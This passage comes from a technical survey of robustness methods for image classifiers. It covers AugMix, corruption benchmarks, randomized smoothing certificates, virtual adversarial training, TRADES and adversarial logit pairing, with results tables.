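The networks so far are all convolutional. They apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they respond similarly to an object wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets all the patches exchange information. It has fewer such regularities built in and must learn more of them from data. If a penalty helps by ruling out directions the model would otherwise have to learn about, it should help transformers more.

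Umakantha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer of similar size (ViT-Small) on ImageNet with several augmentations, including RandAugment and AugMix, each with and without the JS penalty. The penalty raised the transformer's accuracy on ordinary images with every augmentation, and often raised its accuracy on corrupted images by almost 5 points. It helped the ResNet-50 with some augmentations and hurt it with others on both kinds of image.

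Transformers trained with the penalty also classified images by shape more often in a test where each image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with the texture of clocks. Umakantha and colleagues then tried two new tasks, recognizing pet breeds and types of satellite image, by keeping the trained network fixed and replacing only its final layer. Both types of model did better on these tasks when trained with the penalty.

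Part of the transformer's gain may come simply from more weight updates. To fit the extra images into memory, Umakantha and colleagues reduced the transformer's batch from 400 training images to 150 but still trained for 100 passes through the data, so the model with the penalty got about 2.7 times as many updates. The ResNet-50 got a similar increase without a consistent benefit, but transformers usually need longer training, so the transformer may have gained more from the extra updates.

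### Corruptions that resemble the augmentations

AugMix's operations exclude blur, but the model may still be trained on something like motion blur, because averaging shifted copies of an image has a similar effect. Mintun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training each model on overlaid copies of each image, altered with a single type of operation, and then testing it on motion blur. Geometric operations such as shifts helped substantially, while colour operations did not help.

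They then measured the similarity between augmentations and corruptions in general. They represented each image operation by the average change it caused in the last hidden layer of a trained network over 100 images. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average to the closest of 100,000 random draws from the scheme. They used the closest draw because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, they trained on a mixture of images with impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) and images with motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained it.

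AugMix's nine operations have 512 subsets. Mintun and colleagues trained a model on each subset and compared its error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with the distance between the subset's augmentations and that corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, so models tended to make fewer errors on corruptions that were more similar to their training augmentations. In one less obvious case, solarizing brings a scheme closer to impulse noise because both put bright pixels in unexpected places. The distance did not predict error well for brightness.

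### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains much of the gain, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, including warps, noise patterns and obscuring shapes, and selected the ten furthest from ImageNet-C by their measure. They set the strengths so that a model with standard training makes about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed. The resulting benchmark is ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), and they built a CIFAR-10 version the same way.

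The table gives plain error rates for a ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and DeepAugment distorts images inside a second neural network. The last column is the improvement on ImageNet-C̄ divided by the improvement on ImageNet-C, both relative to standard training.

| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
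| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C̄ AugMix improves on standard training by 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian by only 1.1. On CIFAR-10-C̄, AugMix has an error of 16.0%, compared with 27.1% for standard training. This improvement is about 70% of its gain on CIFAR-10-C.

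The new benchmark, ImageNet-C̄, is not simply harder. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, such as one pretrained on a very large image collection. These models' errors were not consistently higher on ImageNet-C̄, and three of the five did better on it.

AugMix's remaining gain is also uneven. Almost half of it comes from one corruption, blue sample noise, where the error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. This noise resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues concede that their measure may have overestimated the distance. AugMix made almost no difference on two sparkle patterns (32.4% to 32.3% and 76.7% to 76.4%) and slightly increased the error on two others. Without blue sample noise and a checkerboard corruption, its average error would be 54.3%, about 3 points below standard training.

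AugMix therefore helps with unfamiliar corruptions, but considerably less than its ImageNet-C score implies. The regression theory suggests that the penalty has the same limitation as the views, because it removes only the directions that the augmentation perturbs and so gives no protection against corruptions in other directions. Mintun and colleagues benchmarked AugMix as a whole, so their results can't show whether the gain from the penalty carries over better than the gain from the views.

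### Photographs that differ without being corrupted

Every corruption discussed so far is a computer operation applied to an existing photograph. Real images also differ from the training data because of new cameras, places, weather or styles. Mintun and colleagues cite two earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to such natural shifts. They suggest, without testing it, that robustness carries over when the artificial and natural changes look alike, and that the two studies' data may have differed in how similar these changes were.

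The evidence from other corruption methods is mixed. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) tested a method that trains on deliberately difficult distortions. The test sets included ImageNet-V2, which contains newly collected photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the objects. One version of the method reduced the mCE from 82.4% to 79.6% and raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 18.0% to 23.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fell from 63.0% to 60.8%, roughly in line with a fall on the original test set. Another version had a worse mCE than standard training but raised accuracy on ImageNet-R to 21.7%. In these results, mCE was a poor predictor of accuracy on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R.

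In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) modify a network's early filters so that the features change less under corruption. They tested this on six networks that label every pixel of an image, measuring the average overlap between predicted and true regions. On artificially corrupted street scenes, the overlap rose by an average of 4.1 points across the six networks. On ACDC, which contains real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, it rose by only 0.9 points, and for two of the networks it fell slightly. The network that gained the most on artificial corruptions, 6.3 points, lost 0.2 points on ACDC.

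The results for these methods show that an improvement on artificial corruptions can largely disappear on real ones. The methods differ from AugMix, though, so the results don't establish how much AugMix helps on natural shifts.

### Where the methods rank in 2025 and 2026

AugMix is no longer among the best methods on CIFAR, but its descendant NoisyMix is. In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues described NoisyMix as the top method for corruption robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. NoisyMix combines AugMix's views and JS penalty with Noisy Feature Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and adds noise in both the images and the network's hidden features.

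Siedel and colleagues' own recipe adds synthetic images from a generative model to the training set and repaints some of the images in the style of paintings. It also uses TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation of random strength per image, random erasing of patches, and noise. They compared it with other methods on a Wide ResNet. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10-C̄ |
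|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.55% | 48.11% | 70.50% |
| AugMix | 86.57% | 62.97% | 82.50% |
| TrivialAugment | 87.10% | 64.99% | 84.28% |
| TrivialAugment, erasing and noise | 91.71% | 71.16% | 86.13% |
| NoisyMix | 92.35% | 72.36% | not reported |
| Synthetic and stylized images, TrivialAugment, erasing and noise | 92.41% | 72.86% | 86.50% |

With twice as much training, their best recipes reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.90% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 92.80% and 72.78% for NoisyMix. The lead was much larger on a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, at about 50% against 41%.

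The AugMix row probably shows results for the mixed views without the JS penalty. Its 13.4% error on CIFAR-10-C is close to the 13.1% in the original ablation for mixed views alone, and Siedel and colleagues treat the penalty as a separate addition. TrivialAugment has a small lead over AugMix, but the comparison is confounded on the first two benchmarks because TrivialAugment's usual operations include brightness and contrast changes, which are among the test corruptions. However, it also leads on CIFAR-10-C̄.

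When Siedel and colleagues added the JS penalty to their own recipe, accuracy rose by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C but fell by 0.8 on CIFAR-100-C and by 2.9 on the corrupted Tiny ImageNet, even though the penalty tripled the number of images per step. They don't isolate the reason, but results from Yang, Dong and colleagues suggest two possibilities. The penalty's data savings are largest when data is scarce, and this recipe adds a million synthetic images. The penalty also does harm when augmentation is too strong, and repainting an image changes it a lot.

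AugMix ranked in the middle of the methods compared on ImageNet by Yang, Shi and colleagues in 2026. For a ResNet-50, the mCE was 76.7% with standard training, 72.8% with AugMix, 71.7% with Mixup and 70.3% with TrivialAugment. A modern training recipe, with stronger augmentation and better optimization, reduced it to 66.5%. A newer and larger network, ConvNeXt-Base, reached 53.6%. AugMix's gain of 3.9 points is much smaller than the 12 points in the original paper. These models follow standard PyTorch recipes, so the AugMix model may use torchvision's version, which omits the penalty. That could explain part of the difference.

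In this comparison, AugMix also helped on dissimilar corruptions, reducing the mCE on ImageNet-C̄ by 4.6 points, slightly more than on ImageNet-C. The new filter method's results were closer to what Mintun and colleagues would expect. Adding it to AugMix lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1% but raised it on ImageNet-C̄ from 74.8% to 75.4%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.2% to 74.9%.

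NoisyMix still uses the JS penalty, but the strongest recent recipe on small images does not. Siedel and colleagues list TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing as the components of PyTorch's best image classifiers, but not the JS penalty.

### Flat minima

One general explanation for corruption robustness concerns the shape of the loss. Training ends near a minimum, a setting of the weights from which small changes raise the loss. As the weights move away from the minimum, the loss rises slowly if the minimum is flat and quickly if it is sharp.

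Flatness could help with corrupted images because distorting an input has the same effect as changing the weights. If the first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W, and a corruption adds δ to x, then

W(x + δ) = (W + W δ xᵀ / ‖x‖²) x

Corrupting the image has the same effect on the layer's output as slightly changing the layer's weights. A network that is robust to changes in its weights should therefore also be robust to some changes in its input, including kinds absent from its training data.

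Some results are consistent with this. In the ImageNet-C comparison by Yang, Shi and colleagues, standard training reached 39.2% accuracy. DAMP, which perturbs the weights during training, reached 41.4%, and AdaSAP, a pruning method designed to find flat minima, reached 43.3%. AdaSAP also used an improved training recipe, which could account for some of its lead.

Yang, Shi and colleagues also looked directly at how flat the loss is, but as a function of the input instead of the weights. They ranked the early filters of a ResNet-18 by how much their output changes under corruption, switched off either the more stable or the less stable half, and retrained a final classifier on clean images. The network that kept the stable filters lost less accuracy on corrupted images, and its loss rose more slowly as they perturbed the input. This is close to true by construction, because they had selected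 those filters for responding little to changes in the input.

Flatness can explain why a method improves robustness to corruptions it never trained on, but not why the improvement depends so strongly on the corruption. The weight change in the equation depends on both the image and the corruption, and a minimum can be flat in some directions and steep in others. Patch Gaussian's gain almost vanished on ImageNet-C̄, while AugMix kept more than half of its gain. A single flatness value per model could not have predicted both the ImageNet-C scores and that difference. Mintun and colleagues' similarity measure accounts for the difference better because it compares each augmentation with each corruption separately.

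## Consistency under random noise and certified robustness

The methods so far enforce consistency between views that no adversary has altered, and none guarantees robustness to attacks. Jeong and Shin (2020) use the same kind of training to help obtain such a guarantee in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. They penalize disagreement between a classifier's predictions on copies of an image with different random noise, then classify by majority vote over such copies. For each input, they can certify with high confidence a radius within which no perturbation changes the outcome of the vote.

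### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier f. To classify an image x, it makes many copies of x, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), runs f on each copy, and returns the class that f chooses most often. Earlier papers had proved loose robustness guarantees for this scheme, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

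Let p be the probability that f chooses the winning class on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the vote has the same winner for every perturbed image x + δ whose perturbation δ has an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The L2 length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84 and the certified radius is 0.42. If p rises to 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.64 and the radius nearly doubles, to 0.82. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of the full 255 steps to one pixel, or of 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels.

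The proof is based on the worst possible base classifier f. An attack moves the centre of the noise cloud from x to x + δ, and we know only that f chooses the winning class on a share p of the cloud around x. The f for which the winning class loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. If the attack covers that distance, the centre of the cloud lies on the boundary and the winning class has exactly half the votes. With any other f that has the same p, the winning class has at least as many votes after the same attack. For example, with σ at 0.5 and p at 0.8, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the winning class's share to no less than 59.5%.

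The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 · √3072, or about 28, while the radii above are below 1.

The formula treats all the losing classes as one. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version that uses the runner-up's probability p₂, which gives a radius of σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the two-class form certifies nothing when p is one half or less, while the runner-up form can still give a positive radius. For example, with σ at 0.5, a winner with 45% of the votes and a runner-up with 20% give a radius of 0.18.

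Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. The procedure abstains if the bound is one half or less. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the guessed class, the bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

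### Why agreement enlarges the radius

The radius depends on how often the noisy copies vote for the same class. If f gave the same output on every noisy copy of x, p would be 1 and the vote would be as stable as the procedure can certify. Jeong and Shin therefore add a penalty for differences between the copies. For an image x with true class y and noisy copies x + δ₁ to x + δₘ, they minimize the average over the copies of

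−ln f_y(x + δᵢ) + λ · CE( f̄(x), f(x + δᵢ) )

Here f outputs class probabilities and f̄(x) is its mean prediction over the m copies. The first term trains the model to classify noisy images correctly, and the second pulls each prediction towards the mean. Two copies per image are enough in practice.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and the model outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and ship on eight of ten noisy copies and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the other two. Cat gets 80% of the votes, and the mean prediction is (0.64, 0.26, 0.10). If the model output this mean on every copy, cat would get all the votes with the same average probability. The vote counts only the top class on each copy, so a moderately confident model with steady predictions gets a larger radius than one that is very confident on most copies and wrong on the rest. On a test image of a handwritten digit, Jeong and Shin found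 that their penalty produced lower but more consistent confidence than other training methods.

The gradient also flows through the mean prediction, so the entropy term in the cross-entropy penalty affects training. On MNIST with σ at 1, the average certified radius was 1.62 without a penalty, 1.68 with the best squared-difference penalty, 1.71 with the best KL penalty and 1.75 with cross-entropy. With a large λ, the squared-difference and KL penalties often pushed predictions close to uniform, which the entropy term discourages.

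### Results and training cost

Jeong and Shin compared their penalty with two methods designed for smoothed classifiers. SmoothAdv attacks an approximation of the smoothed classifier and trains on the attacked images. MACER uses no attacks and maximizes an approximation of the certified radius. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The average certified radius counts misclassified images as zero.

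| Training | Certified accuracy, radius 0 | radius 0.5 | radius 1.0 | radius 1.5 | Average certified radius | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 0.525 | 4.6 hours |
| Noisy images, penalty with λ = 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% | 0.725 | not reported |
| Noisy images, penalty with λ = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 0.737 | 8.7 hours |
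| SmoothAdv, best settings | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 0.717 | 23.1 hours |
| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 0.691 | 14.1 hours |
| Stability training | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% | 0.521 | not reported |

With λ = 10, the consistency penalty raised certified accuracy by 14 points at radius 1.0 and lowered it by less than one point at radius 0. With λ = 20, it matched the attack-based method, SmoothAdv, in a little over a third of the training time. SmoothAdv was stronger at the highest noise level, σ = 1, with an average certified radius of 0.785 compared with 0.742 for the penalty. Adding the penalty to SmoothAdv raised its average radius to 0.799.

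On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the penalty raised certified accuracy from 37% to 41% at radius 1.0 and from 29% to 37% at radius 1.5. It lowered accuracy from 57% to 54% at radius 0. SmoothAdv reached 43% at radius 1.0 and 37% at radius 1.5. These figures come from 500 test images, so a two-point difference is only ten images.

Stability training, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses the clean prediction as the target. In this comparison, it did no better on average than training on noisy images alone, and its accuracy dropped to chance when λ was 5 or more. Jeong and Shin attribute this to the requirement that the model also do well on clean images. A smoothed classifier never runs its base classifier on the clean image, so agreement with the clean prediction is less useful than agreement among the noisy copies.

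### Stable but wrong

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The consistency penalty likewise rewards stable predictions whether or not they are correct. On MNIST with σ = 1, Jeong and Shin got 81.6% accuracy at λ = 35. At λ = 40, the classifier had the largest possible certified radius on its inputs, but its accuracy was 11.3%, about the same as guessing.

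Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can reach any average certified radius, given enough noisy copies. The metric also increases far more with progress on easy images than on hard ones. With σ at 1, raising p, the probability of a correct prediction under noise, from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. They set a new record for the metric on CIFAR-10 with changes that included discarding hard images during training.

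They also found that consistency training, SmoothAdv and similar methods all did worse on hard images than plain training on noisy images. For the consistency penalty, a likely reason is that when the mean prediction favours the wrong class, pulling predictions towards the mean makes more of the noisy copies vote for that class. The certified accuracies in the CIFAR-10 table are therefore better evidence than the averages, and they show a gain at medium and large radii but a loss at radius 0 that grows with λ.

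### What carries the guarantee

The guarantee comes from the vote at test time, so a network trained with the consistency penalty but deployed without the vote has no certificate. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds however f was trained, and the procedure measures p separately for each test image. If consistency training fails on an image, the certified radius shrinks or the procedure abstains, but any certificate it issues is just as reliable.

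The radius is useful only if f also classifies noisy images well. This usually requires training on the same kind of noise, because ordinary training images include almost nothing that looks like a photograph under heavy Gaussian noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares models trained with and without noise, using Laplace or uniform noise and certificates for L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, three older smoothing methods certified 10% to 13% of images when the base classifier was trained without noise, and 56% to 70% when it was trained with noise.

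The penalty is added to these two parts. In Jeong and Shin's experiment, training on noisy images without the penalty already gave 42.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and the penalty raised this to 50.9%.

AugMix and UDA models do not classify by voting over noisy copies of the input, and they are not trained on the noise used in that vote. One could still apply the voting procedure to such a model, and any radius it produced would be valid. But AugMix deliberately excludes noise from its training views, so an AugMix model would probably misclassify most of the noisy copies, and the procedure would often abstain or certify a wrong class.

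### Cost, small radii and other kinds of change

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image using 100,000 noisy copies, and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies. An ImageNet prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, though it still required 100 passes through the network instead of one.

Larger radii require more noise, which destroys information that f uses. With λ = 20, Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 accuracy at radius 0 fell from 75.9% at σ = 0.25 to 43.8% at σ = 1. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives artificial examples in which the certified radius falls to zero as σ grows, and the largest achievable radius shrinks as the input dimension rises. Cohen and colleagues argue, however, that high-resolution photographs remain recognizable under more noise, so σ can grow with the resolution.

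Gaussian noise protects against perturbations of limited L2 length. Many attacks instead limit the change to each colour value, often to 8 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes every value by 8 steps has an L2 length of 8/255 · √3072, or about 1.74. Jeong and Shin's best certified accuracy at radius 1.75 without attack-based training was 21.0%. By comparison, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists 35.3% for the best methods that certify the 8-step limit directly. Other noise distributions give guarantees for other distances, and *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to image transformations such as blur.

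The certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of the image the classifier receives. If fog has already changed the image, the radius is measured from the foggy version. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C and found that certified robustness fell by up to 56% on corruptions such as blur, fog and frost. To address this, they combined varied augmentations, as in AugMix, with a consistency penalty over noisy copies of the augmented images. This improved certified robustness on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by an average of 18.3% over other augmentation methods.

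### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Newer smoothing methods often remove the noise before classification instead of training the classifier to handle it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on a method in which a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, denoises each copy before a large pretrained classifier labels it for the vote. That classifier has 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

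Consistency training still serves as a baseline for these methods. On MNIST with σ at 0.25, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports an average certified radius of 0.928 for consistency training and 0.784 for diffusion denoising with a pretrained classifier. MNIST is an easy task with small images, so this is weak evidence about ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling used in certification with a formula and reports a nearly tenfold speedup.

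The main alternative, which needs no sampling, is a 1-Lipschitz network, whose vector of class scores never moves further than its input does. If the top score leads the next by 1.0, no perturbation with an L2 length below 1/√2, about 0.71, can change the class. Brau and colleagues describe how designers build this limit into every layer, so that a single pass through the network gives both the prediction and a certificate that holds with certainty.

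The drawback of Lipschitz networks is lower certified accuracy at larger radii. BRONet-L, a Lipschitz network from 2025, has 81.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certifies 57.2% of images at radius 0.28 and 42.5% at 0.42. Jeong and Shin's model from 2020, with σ at 0.25, has lower accuracy at radius 0 (75.9%) but certifies 67.5% of images at radius 0.25 and 57.6% at 0.5. Lipschitz networks have also been hard to scale up. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion weights on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

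## Penalties that compare a clean input with an attacked one

Consistency between random views gives almost no protection against an attacker who can choose the perturbation. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with stability training, which uses random noise. It classified 94.64% of the clean test images correctly, but only 0.15% after a 20-step PGD attack. Randomized smoothing addresses this with a vote at test time. Virtual adversarial training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing instead search for a damaging perturbation during training and penalize the difference between the predictions on the clean and perturbed inputs.

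### Virtual adversarial training

An attack on a classifier normally uses the true label, because it tries to raise the loss on that label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement so that they could use unlabelled data. For any input x, they look for the perturbation r, of L2 length at most ε, that maximizes

KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + r) )

and add this maximum to the training loss, with f(x) as a fixed target. The model's current prediction stands in for the missing label, which is why they call the method "virtual".

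Gradient ascent from r = 0 can't find this perturbation. The divergence is zero there and never negative, so its gradient at that point is zero as well. For small r, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and it grows fastest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. For a CIFAR-10 image H has 3,072 rows and columns, which makes it too expensive to compute at every step. Power iteration approximates the eigenvector without computing H:

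1. Draw a random vector d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to r at the point r = ξd, where ξ is one millionth. The result is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if needed, then set r = εd.

Multiplying by H stretches d most in the direction the model is most sensitive to. Suppose H has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and the random vector d is (0.6, 0.8) along the two eigenvectors. Multiplying by H gives (5.4, 0.8), or about (0.99, 0.15) after rescaling. The value of dᵀHd, which determines the divergence, rises from 3.9 to 8.8, where the maximum is 9. One iteration was also enough in practice. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Training takes at most three times the usual computation.

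Without the iteration, r is random noise, and the results are worse. On a smaller network with the same 4,000 labels, the error was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with virtual adversarial ones. With 100 MNIST labels, the errors were 6.81% and 1.36%, respectively. Random perturbations also make the gradient noisier, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. When Miyato and colleagues averaged nine random perturbations per update on MNIST to reduce the noise, the random version still did worse.

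These are errors on ordinary images, the kind of error that virtual adversarial training was designed to reduce. Miyato and colleagues also found that their CIFAR-10 model resisted perturbations better than a model trained without the penalty, but they generated those perturbations with the same approximation that they used in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the model would do under a stronger attack. UDA and FixMatch later did far better than virtual adversarial training at learning from few labels.

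### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses nearly the same penalty to make a model robust. In its usual form it minimizes

−ln f_y(x) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the attacker's limit, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The training procedure starts at x plus a tiny amount of random noise, since the gradient at x itself is zero, and then takes ten PGD steps to increase the divergence. Ordinary adversarial training instead applies the label to the attacked image and has no separate term for the clean one.

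The justification for the penalty comes from splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get the model to misclassify. The model gets some of these inputs wrong even without an attack, and their share is the natural error. The rest are inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. Their share is the boundary error, so

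robust error = natural error + boundary error

The table shows this for CIFAR-10 models that Zhang and colleagues tested with a 20-step PGD attack, which could change each pixel value by at most about 8/255. The boundary error is the difference between the other two columns.

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability training | 5.4% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
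| Adversarial training | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

Reducing the natural error requires labels, but once we know which inputs the model classifies correctly, we can define the boundary error without them, because the attack makes the prediction on such an input wrong exactly when it changes the prediction. A penalty on the difference between f(x) and f(x + δ) therefore targets the boundary error directly.

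Zhang and colleagues prove this for two classes. Let the model output a score s(x) whose sign gives the class. An attack on a correctly classified x succeeds if some x′ within the limit satisfies s(x) · s(x′) ≤ 0. This condition is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. They replace it with the maximum of

φ( s(x) · s(x′) / λ )

over all allowed x′, where φ is a loss such as max(1 − a, 0), which is at least 1 whenever a is zero or negative. Every boundary error then adds at least 1 to the sum of the penalties, so the average penalty can't be smaller than the boundary error. Adding a standard bound on the natural error gives an upper bound on the robust error. They also prove that no tighter bound can hold for every data distribution and every classifier.

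They checked the bound on real data by training a model to tell handwritten 1s from 3s. The two sides of the inequality differed by 0.006 to 0.007, a gap they describe as very small. The robust error itself was only about 0.006, so the bound was about twice the true value.

The TRADES proof doesn't cover the version that researchers train in practice. Zhang and colleagues call their extension to more than two classes a heuristic, and PGD only approximates the worst perturbation. KL divergence can also be small when an attack changes the predicted class. If the model outputs (0.51, 0.49) on the clean image and (0.49, 0.51) on the attacked one, the predicted class changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008. The error still splits exactly into clean error and boundary error for any number of classes, which is a good reason to compare a clean prediction with an attacked one, but a low TRADES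 penalty does not guarantee a low boundary error.

The two parts of the error can also conflict. In an artificial example, the inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates every ε, the distance the attacker can move an input. A classifier that labels every clean input correctly can have its prediction changed on every input by the attacker. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has an error of 50% with or without an attack. On CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. With β at 5, robust accuracy was 50.6% and clean accuracy was 81.7%.

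### Unlabelled data in adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues point out that the TRADES penalty does not use labels, so a model can also train on it with unlabelled images. This could help a lot, because learning to resist attacks takes much more data than learning ordinary classification.

Two papers measured how much unlabelled data improves robustness. Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, started from 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding unlabelled images improved robust accuracy by 21.7%, more than 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection to CIFAR-10 and beat the best earlier results by more than 5 points, both in accuracy under strong attacks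 and in accuracy certified by randomized smoothing.

Carmon and colleagues used robust self-training. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes the procedure as training an ordinary model on the labelled data, using it to label the unlabelled data, and then training a robust model on both. The ordinary model provides the labels because it is accurate on clean inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines this procedure with TRADES. On unlabelled images, the penalty pulls the robust model's prediction on the attacked image towards the prediction that the ordinary model, now fixed, makes on the clean one.

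TRADES was still a standard baseline in 2026. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) list it among the benchmarks for adversarial training and note that comparisons between such methods conventionally exclude extra data.

### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) trains on a mixture of labeled clean and attacked images, and penalizes the L2 difference between the logits (the raw class scores before softmax) of each image and its attacked copy. Adding 2 to every logit of one image can change this penalty, but leaves the probabilities and their KL divergence unchanged. Unlike the attack in TRADES, the attack here uses labels and doesn't look for the largest disagreement between the two predictions.

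Kannan and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training leaves out useful information. It trains the model to classify both a cat photograph and its attacked copy as cats, but does not teach it that one is a copy of the other.

Their main result was on ImageNet, where earlier defences had almost no effect against multi-step attacks. With perturbations of up to 16/255, accuracy under attack was 3.9% for adversarial training and 27.9% for ALP. All the attacks were targeted, meaning they tried to make the model predict one particular wrong class, and they used at most ten PGD steps.

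A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered the model's accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, it classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

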